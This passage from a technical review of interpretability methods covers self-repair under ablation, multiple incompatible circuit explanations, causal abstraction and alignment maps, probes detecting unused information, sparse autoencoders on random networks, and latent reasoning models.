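It is less clear how far the method extends beyond this task. Gong and colleagues tested it on 12 further cases, using freezing to measure how much repair each head did. Their ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of them, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

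### The counterweight account

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what looks like repair is a fixed opposing influence that the ablation releases. According to the paper, earlier researchers couldn't have known this because an ablation tests only one point, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that had been responding in proportion all along.

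They therefore varied the size of the intervention. In their main task, four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They used a dose $\lambda$ to set the core's activity between its value on the statement and its value on the partner. At $\lambda = 1$ the core is untouched, at 0 it carries no information about truth, and at −1 it carries the opposite signal.

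They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. Their law says that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core's signal is absent, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of its connection to the core. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, the component passes the core's signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If it is negative, the component works against the signal, and they call it a counterweight.

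One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a slope of −0.73, and its own contribution on false statements is −0.10. It therefore pushes against the correct verdict by 0.83 logits in the untouched model, but by only 0.10 when the core's signal is gone. A researcher who simply deleted the signal would see the neuron's contribution improve by 0.73 and might call this repair, but the contribution improved only because the signal the neuron opposes was gone.

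Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 because they raise or lower the scores of words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not hold for components in general. The weights provide better evidence that the connections exist before any ablation. Components tended to have steeper slopes when the direction they read from more closely matched the direction the core writes in, with a correlation of 0.73.

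The evidence for a straight line is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it halfway between those doses. It captured 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. However, by their measure of error, joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new points about four times as well as the line, and a curve did about six times as well. They acknowledge that the test shows the response is smooth but doesn't establish that it is linear.

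Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 small, varying the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads from the published circuit lie in later layers where this signal can reach them. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and most of these were backup heads. Head 10.7, one of the two that make the right name less likely, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the three exceptions were backup heads that barely responded. The third was the other opposing head, 11.10, whose response was curved. The response became a straight line when they controlled head 10.7 as well, which suggests that 11.10 had been receiving the signal through 10.7.

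Head 10.7 is a convincing case of released opposition, but a negative slope isn't enough to show that the backups are counterweights. A head whose own contribution is 0.2 and whose slope is −0.1 would add 0.1 to the right name in the intact model and 0.2 when the name movers' signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues would class it as a counterweight, although it adds to the right name in both cases and adds more when the name movers fail, as a backup would.

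Conditional co-ablation would give this head a positive score, because ablating it has a larger effect after the first ablation. A head that only opposed would get a negative score, because it would have nothing left to oppose. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest.

They do seem to conflict over head 10.6, one of the backups that barely responded in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment. Gong and colleagues use it as their main example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. But they removed three heads entirely, whereas Ahmad and colleagues altered the signal from two and left name mover 10.0 in place, which may have been enough to keep 10.6 from responding.

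### What would decide between the two readings

A backup that switches on and a standing influence differ most clearly in how they respond to a weakening signal. The backup should stay at its resting level until the loss of signal reaches some threshold, while the standing influence should begin to change as soon as the signal weakens.

For another purpose, Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much performance dropped when they then ablated a backup head. The average drop was 0.047 logits with the name movers intact, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104 with them removed. The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold, which favours Ahmad and colleagues. But these are averages over eight heads and many prompts. If each head switched on at a different point on each prompt, the average could still rise smoothly. A decisive experiment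 would weaken the name movers in many small steps on single prompts and track one backup head at a time.

Another test is to block the route by which the signal reaches a particular head. If that head is opposing the name movers' output, hiding the output from it alone should weaken its opposition, even while the rest of the network still receives the output. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the Pythia models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using the name task. The heads that suppress the right name did suppress it less. The backups, which had contributed more after a full ablation, barely changed or contributed slightly less.

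That is evidence that these backups aren't simply released when they stop receiving the name movers' output. It doesn't rule out an indirect connection like the one between heads 10.7 and 11.10, because the signal could still have reached the backups through other components.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much each process contributes. They split the loss that reaches the output, $H$, as follows:

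$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, $R$ is the suppression it releases, $B$ is the change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of rescaling. Ablating ten heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, led to changes in the rest of the network that compensated for 0.97 logits of the lost contribution. Released suppression ($R$) supplied 0.32 of this, other components ($B$) 0.51, and rescaling ($N$) the remainder.

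This shows that released suppression is a substantial part of self-repair in that model, but we can't tell from it how much of the rest is true backup. $B$ is whatever remains after accounting for the identified suppressing heads and rescaling, so it would include an MLP neuron like the one in Gemma, whose contribution rises only because it opposes less.

The balance between released suppression and compensation by other heads also differs between models trained on the same data. After ablations that removed about 0.8 logits, released suppression contributed 0.58 logits in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and other heads contributed 0.17. In the 1-billion-parameter model, released suppression contributed nothing and other heads contributed 1.11 logits, more than the ablation had removed.

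Most of that response in the 1-billion-parameter model came from one head, yet freezing it reduced the output by only 0.10. When Gupta and colleagues froze the suppressing heads too, the output fell by another 0.94. The suppressing heads probably respond to the signal for the right name wherever it comes from, so they kept suppressing it while the backup head supplied it and suppressed it less when the backup head was frozen. If so, weaker suppression compensated for the frozen backup head, and freezing either kind of head alone would understate its part in the repair.

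Larger Pythia models recovered less of the loss from an ablation. When a component contributing 0.5 logits was removed, the 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss and slightly more, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. The larger model's backups did help, since freezing them in a separate test made the damage worse. On this task, an ablation that barely changes the output is therefore weaker evidence that a component is unimportant in a small model than in a large one.

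## When several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence

Several explanations can fit the evidence equally well even when a network has no redundant pathways. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. Suppose a café's receipts show only totals, and every customer buys one tea and one cake for £5. You could not work out the price of the tea from any number of these receipts, but you could if one customer bought two teas and a cake. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

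Unlike redundancy, which is a property of the network alone, non-identifiability also depends on the evidence and on which explanations the researcher allows, so a new kind of experiment can remove it.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks so small that they could check every candidate circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried to find out which logic gates (AND, OR and so on) the network uses, and where.

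Researchers have tried two strategies. In "where-then-what", they find a circuit and then interpret its parts. In "what-then-where", they start with an algorithm and look for it in the activations.

For the first strategy, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each of these circuits by labelling its neurons with logic gates. An interpretation was valid if some boundary on each neuron's activation separated its gate's 0s from its 1s, and if the gates fitted together from one layer to the next. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

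Two different labels can fit the data on a single neuron perfectly. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. One neuron in that circuit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. The neuron computes "not both" if the boundary between activations read as 0 and those read as 1 is low, and "neither" if it is higher.

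Even with the boundary fixed, a neuron in the next layer has two possible labels. Its inputs are one neuron labelled "not both" and another labelled "neither". It could be computing whether at least one of those labels is true, or it could be copying "not both". The two explanations differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, and no input to the network can produce that combination. Ordinary data therefore can't distinguish them, but a researcher could by forcing the two earlier neurons into that combination. Both ambiguities arise without a spare pathway.

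For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 ways to place these algorithms in the network that passed a causal test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, but only up to four gates.

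The totals exaggerate the number of real contradictions. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but both would be true of a network with two working copies of that algorithm. Other conflicts arise because every label has to be a two-valued gate. A neuron with three levels of activity encodes both "not both" and "neither", and a description that allowed more than two values could capture the two together. But the labels that differ only on an impossible combination do contradict each other, because they imply different results when someone forces that combination.

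### Causal abstraction, step by step

The causal test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which sets out when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

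Suppose a researcher thinks that a network follows this algorithm and that certain neurons hold the result of the first comparison. An interchange intervention tests this by combining activation patching with a prediction:

1. Choose two inputs. In the base input, both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". In the source input, the first pair differs.
2. Run the algorithm on the source and record the result of the first comparison, "different".
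3. Run the algorithm on the base with that result substituted. The first pair now counts as different and the second as matching, so the predicted answer is "no".
4. Run the network on the source, record the activations of the chosen neurons, and copy them into its run on the base.
5. Check whether the network also answers "no".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests that the network passes:

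$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \,\in X} \mathbf{1}\big[A(b,s) = N(b,s)\big]$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $A(b,s)$ is the algorithm's answer on base $b$ with one value taken from source $s$, and $N(b,s)$ is the network's answer after the matching swap. The bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm is a true abstraction, changing the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

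Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network with two neurons dedicated to the first comparison, $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero exactly when the first two shapes match. Trained networks seldom have such a clear structure. An earlier study of a network that had learned the task found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the algorithm's steps. It found the steps only after rotating the activation space, which replaces individual neurons with new axes that each mix several of them.

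Researchers find such a rotation through training, which adjusts the axes until swapping values along them gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a reversible translation between activations and the values a researcher wants to swap.

The result depends heavily on how flexible the map may be. Another system from Geiger and colleagues has two internal values, each 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, but no other part of the system reads it. $D_2$ is the final answer, which the system computes from all four shapes in one step. Now translate these values as follows:

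$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_1 = D_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$B_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. Take a base input in which both pairs match, so all four values are 1, and swap in $B_1 = 0$ from a source whose first pair differs. $B_2$ is still 1, so translating back sets $D_2$ equal to $D_1$, which is now 0. The answer changes to "no", as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted answer, so the system gets a perfect score even though $D_1$ has no influence on its answer. The answer changed in this example only because translating back changed $D_2$ as well as $D_1$.

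### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a sufficiently flexible map can do this in general. Their theorem has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
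4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task, as does the algorithm.

It follows that some alignment map gives the network perfect interchange-intervention accuracy for the algorithm, whichever algorithm it is.

By the second premise, the activations identify the network's input exactly, so a map of unlimited complexity can calculate each variable in the algorithm and store it separately. After a swap, the map has to translate the new combination of values into an activation that leads to the predicted output. The third premise guarantees that such an activation exists, and the first ensures that the map doesn't run out of activations to use, since a list of inputs can't fill a continuous space. In effect, the map contains the algorithm and a table of how the network responds to every activation.

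The premises are fairly easy to satisfy. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a randomly initialised transformer, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though such models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

An untrained network doesn't satisfy the fifth premise, so the theorem doesn't settle whether it would pass. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the name task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks the remaining name. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with a flexible map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100%.

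The maps had to work on sentences outside their training data, so they hadn't simply memorised whole sentences. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only new names. The maps had apparently learned something specific to the names, which counts against treating the perfect score as a discovery about the networks.

### Restricting the map

The usual reply is that the maps should be restricted. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a permitted class of maps, and most researchers permit only linear ones, such as rotations. That restriction would rule out the system with $D_1$ and $D_2$, because under a linear map a given change in $B_1$ always shifts the activations in the same direction. In that system, changing the first pair from matching to different has to turn "yes" into "no" if the second pair matches, and "no" into "yes" if it doesn't.

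Linear maps also gave more sensible results in the Pythia experiment. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training, whereas the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own and neared 100% only at the end.

A linear search can miss a mechanism that the network encodes non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues point to small recurrent networks that store the order of symbols by magnitude, in onion-like layers, but they know of no such case for a variable with a causal role in a pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Linear maps aren't completely reliable either, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

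Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. I think the linear restriction is still a reasonable default, but a perfect score under it supports only the claim that the network implements the algorithm if it encodes the variables linearly. The score can't also be evidence that the encoding is linear. Failure on new names is more informative because it reveals overfitting even if we don't know the right class of maps.

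### Two ways to add on a circle

The rival explanations so far have concerned a single network, but networks that do the same task can also differ, so an explanation that is right for one may be wrong for another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. They mostly analyse networks that place the numbers around a circle, and they describe two ways these networks add them.

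The Clock algorithm combines rotations by adding the two numbers' angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The two algorithms assign these scores to a candidate answer $c$ for the sum of $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

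where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. Both scores are highest for the correct $c$. The Pizza score has an extra factor that shrinks as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks compensate by combining several circles with different spacings.

The logits help tell the two algorithms apart. In a network whose attention weights were fixed to be equal, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like the Clock algorithm. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. The researchers suggest this happened because the Clock algorithm has to multiply, which attention can do, while the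 Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took two of the original networks, one of each type, and examined the numbers going into groups of MLP neurons tuned to the same spacing. Adding angles should produce a ring of points, while averaging positions should produce a filled disc. Both networks had a disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise in practice.

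*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a common algorithm, at a more abstract level. Despite "low level differences" between the two networks, it describes both as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers.

The disc is good evidence against the Clock at that point in the network, but it doesn't by itself explain why the logits differed. Zhong and colleagues had measured how independent the correct answer's score was of the distance between $a$ and $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for their typical Pizza network and 0.85 for their typical Clock network. Whether two networks that differ in this way use "the same algorithm" depends partly on which differences an explanation may ignore, and the experiments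 can't determine that.

### Different data, different circuits

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so automatic methods estimate how much each connection matters, average the estimates over many inputs, and keep the connections with the highest scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested whether such methods consistently return the same circuit. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

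Across three models and three tasks, rerunning the circuit search on random resamples of the same data produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.56. A proposed provisional standard is to call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8.

Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In one task, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama had to complete a range of years with a later year. Two variants of the same method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections, which disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs respectively. The circuits shared only three of the 35 connections found in total, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains some of this, because the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

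If the evidence doesn't identify a single circuit, we would expect to find circuits with almost equal error but few shared parts. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. Estimation error could also produce different circuits. Some of the circuits were also poor explanations. On the name task, those from the same Llama model disagreed with it on at least 69% of inputs, so their differences don't show that several good explanations fit equally well.

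Later work suggests at least two causes of this instability. One is estimation error. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a more accurate way to score connections, and circuits from resampled data then overlapped at least as much as before. They also found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for differently worded sentences. When the model had to match a verb to a singular or plural noun, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost nothing with those from the other.

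In that case the circuits differ because the model's computation differs between the two groups of sentences. The circuits are compatible, since each can be correct for its own group. A search that averages over both groups may return a mixture of the two circuits that depends on how many sentences of each type are in the data.

### Whether simplicity can break the tie

Choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well helps when one is another with useless parts added, as some of the 85 XOR circuits may be. But the two XOR algorithms, like two identical pathways, are equally simple if negation is free, since each then needs three gates. If negation also counts as a gate, "A or B, but not both" is simpler, but nothing about the network justifies counting it. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask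 why one extra neuron should be enough to dismiss a completely different account.

More basically, an algorithm that is simple for a person to describe may not be simple for a network to implement. The Clock, which adds angles, is easier to describe than the Pizza, which finds the line on which a midpoint lies. But the Clock has to multiply, so the Pizza is easier for a network built mainly from MLPs. On Zhong and colleagues' account, someone who chose the more familiar Clock would have been wrong about the network with fixed attention.

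Geiger and colleagues offer a better argument for simplicity. A network might follow the pair-comparison algorithm on every input except one. Strictly speaking, it would then implement a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. The simpler algorithm is still useful because it lets us describe the odd case as an error in which the network represented two different shapes as the same. It may also predict behaviour on new inputs better. These are reasons to use the simpler description despite the known mismatch, but they don't show that the network computes exactly that algorithm.

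Further interventions may not always single out one explanation either, because some competing explanations may predict the same result for every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare these to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

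## Spurious correlates: information that is present but not used

Some wrong explanations are easier to refute because they name a spurious correlate, which plays no part in producing the behaviour. In the earlier example, every favourable film review was of a comedy and every hostile one was of a horror film. A classifier trained on these reviews might learn to go by genre. A probe for sentiment may still work on its activations, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the classifier judges sentiment.

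This explanation is wrong about the internal cause, because the verdict depends on the genre information. It also fails to reveal what researchers call a shortcut, the network's reliance on a spurious correlate (genre) that happened to go with the right answer in training.

People use "spurious" both for information that a network contains but doesn't use and for shortcuts that it does use, but either problem can occur alone. A probe can find unused information in a network that does its task properly, and an explanation can miss a shortcut without naming a false cause in its place. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether a network uses some information, but they can detect a shortcut by changing only the input, if they have guessed what to change.

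### Why probes succeed on unused information

A probe may be accurate because it has itself learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. A probe could learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%.

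Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. The probes are almost equally accurate, but the linear one has a selectivity of 26.0 points and the other has 4.5, so the linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

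*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but its control tag never changes, so the best model for the control task is one that only memorises. Researchers can instead design a control for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching in early states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

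Even a selective probe may detect information that the network does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe could still tell past from present 82.8% of the time in one network, compared with 82.9% in a network of the same type trained on ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent words. With random starting embeddings, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

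A more direct test of use is to delete the information and see whether the behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by training a linear probe, removing the direction it relied on, and repeating the process until no linear probe could beat guessing the commonest answer. For a direction $w$ of length one, each removal changes an activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

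They applied the method to BERT's final activations. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Deleting this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. This required removing 585 directions from the activations, but removing 585 random directions cut accuracy only to 56.5%, so the number of directions removed doesn't explain the whole drop.

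In that test, BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the words were hidden, deleting the phrase information lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.3. BERT therefore seems to use the phrase information slightly at that stage, and may use it more in earlier layers.

A network can use information in one layer and carry it unused in another. Barez and colleagues point out that activations may contain "leftover" information from earlier processing. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count from activations at the objects' positions in the final layer, but patching those activations had no effect. In middle layers, patching the same positions changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count there, so someone relying on probes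 would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong layer.

Sometimes the unused information is what the model needed to get the right answer. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter language model on a construction like "Anna promised Ben to leave", where the reader must infer that Anna is the one leaving. A probe was right every time, but the model's behaviour was right only 79.2% of the time. Applying the model's output step to its activations also gave 79.2%, which the paper takes as evidence that this step fails to use information present in the activations.

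A gap between a probe and an answer doesn't show that information has been lost, however. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose the model gives these two answers the scores

$$S = (0,\; Z - 2)$$

The second score is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1. Because it is always negative, the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. But anyone who saw the scores could work out the right answer. All the information reached the output, and the error arose only when the model picked the higher score.

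### What survives a random network

The sentiment probes on BERT did no better than probes on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the comparison for two other properties, again with 100 randomised networks for each.

One experiment trained probes on 500 sentences to label each word's part of speech. Only BERT's middle layers still did significantly better when they were compared with random networks instead of guessing, and their margin was much smaller. The other layers may also contain the information, since much of it is available from the identity of the words and survives a pass through random layers.

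The other experiment used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m. The measure was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average location. This time, the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them.

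The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the trained model was ahead by about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. This is strong evidence that the layers learned something about location, but weak evidence that they learned much.

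The experiment shows that most of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings, before the layers processed them. Training produced the embeddings too, so the 0.45 doesn't show that the model's knowledge of geography is an illusion. Names of nearby places probably occur in similar texts and so end up with similar embeddings. Randomising the whole network, as in the sentiment experiment, tests whether training was needed at all.

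Neither comparison tests whether the network uses the information. If a classifier relied entirely on the word "dreadful", a probe for that word might still do no better on the classifier than on a random network, because random networks also carry that information. A trained network might also compute something that no random network contains and then not use it. If a probe does better on a trained network than on a random one, that is evidence only that training contributed to what the probe detects.

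### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder isn't told which concepts to look for, which might make it less likely to find something irrelevant. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of versions with random weights.

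The scoring used a language model, which first labelled each feature. The model was then given examples with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether the feature actually fired on those words. For the largest network, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. For the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower.

Heap and colleagues also replaced each word's embedding in a trained model with new random numbers every time the word occurred. The scores fell almost to chance. The labels therefore seem to depend on each word having a consistent identity. A network with random weights preserves that identity because its weights stay fixed, which may explain why the random networks did so well.

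They also offer a mathematical reason why structure could survive. Suppose an input $x$ is a mixture of a few active features $z$, combined by a matrix $D$. Multiplying it by a layer's random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The same few features are active, and only the directions that represent them have changed. An autoencoder can search for the new directions as it would have for the old ones. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in toy experiments random non-linear layers also produced activations that autoencoders could describe with few features.

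The features of trained and random networks did differ in a way that the scores didn't measure. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across words. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as we would expect if features became more abstract. In random networks most features continued to fire on only one or a few words. A label such as "the word 'river'" can be true of a feature in a random network, so a high score for such labels is not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

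In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. They fixed either the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, or the decoder, which holds each feature's direction, at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. They report that these autoencoders match normal ones on interpretability, on finding single features for concepts such as sentiment, and on editing facts.

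The closest matches mostly come from a third version, in which the directions were only partly random. Each could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. This allows a direction of the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. The learned part $u$ can be substantial, so good results from this version don't show that random directions are enough. With fully random directions, the score for editing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal autoencoders. Reconstruction was also much worse in one type of autoencoder, capturing 58% of the variation in activations instead of 85%.

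The result for single features is stronger, because even with fully random directions, the best feature for a concept identified it 70% of the time, the same as in a normal autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues think size alone could explain this, since their autoencoders had 73,728 features and some in a collection that large will match almost any concept by chance. If they are right, finding a "sentiment feature" in an autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has one.

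They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. One common type of autoencoder captured about two-thirds of the variation in the data but closely matched only three of the true features. Another type found 99.9% of the true features when all were equally common, and 43% when some were much rarer than others. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well whether it finds nearly all the true features or almost none.

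### Readable steps that the answer doesn't need

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, but latent reasoning models feed their own activations back in as input for several rounds before answering. Researchers call these activations latent thoughts, and have found patterns in them that look like reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) tested whether these patterns come from the proposed mechanism and whether the models' answers depend on the patterns.

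When Coconut, a latent reasoning model, solves puzzles by following links from one item to another, the items that lead to the target become more probable over successive thoughts. Earlier researchers interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which explores several paths in parallel before settling on one. Aswal and colleagues built a control that had the same training schedule but used fixed "pause" tokens in place of the recycled activations, and it showed the same pattern. A version of Coconut that kept the recycling but followed an altered schedule showed the reverse. The pattern therefore seems to depend on the training schedule, and recycling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

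The other pattern appears when a model called CODI solves arithmetic problems. Translating its internal states into words often yields the intermediate results of the calculation, as if the model were using a scratchpad. The same translation yielded such results even more often for the pause-token control, although the control solved far fewer problems.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts altogether. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after:

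| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut depends heavily on its thoughts for arithmetic but very little on them for the puzzles, where they look most like a search.

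Redundancy could explain the puzzle result, if another route took over once the thoughts were gone. Aswal and colleagues checked this by running the models on a different prompt and patching in the original thoughts. On the puzzles, this did not help restore the original answer, but patching in the original prompt's activations did. On arithmetic, patching in all the thoughts together worked best for Coconut and CODI.

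They still argue that influence is a matter of degree, because amplifying the most sensitive directions in Coconut's thoughts could change its answers to the puzzles, and did so more often than amplifying random directions. But they multiplied those directions by as much as 100. This shows that the thoughts can affect the answer under extreme conditions, but they may still have almost no effect in normal use.

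### Shortcuts that explanations miss

In all these cases, the explanation includes something the network may not use. An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by omitting something the network relies on but shouldn't. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier model for detecting hip fractures that based its decisions partly on the type of scanner.

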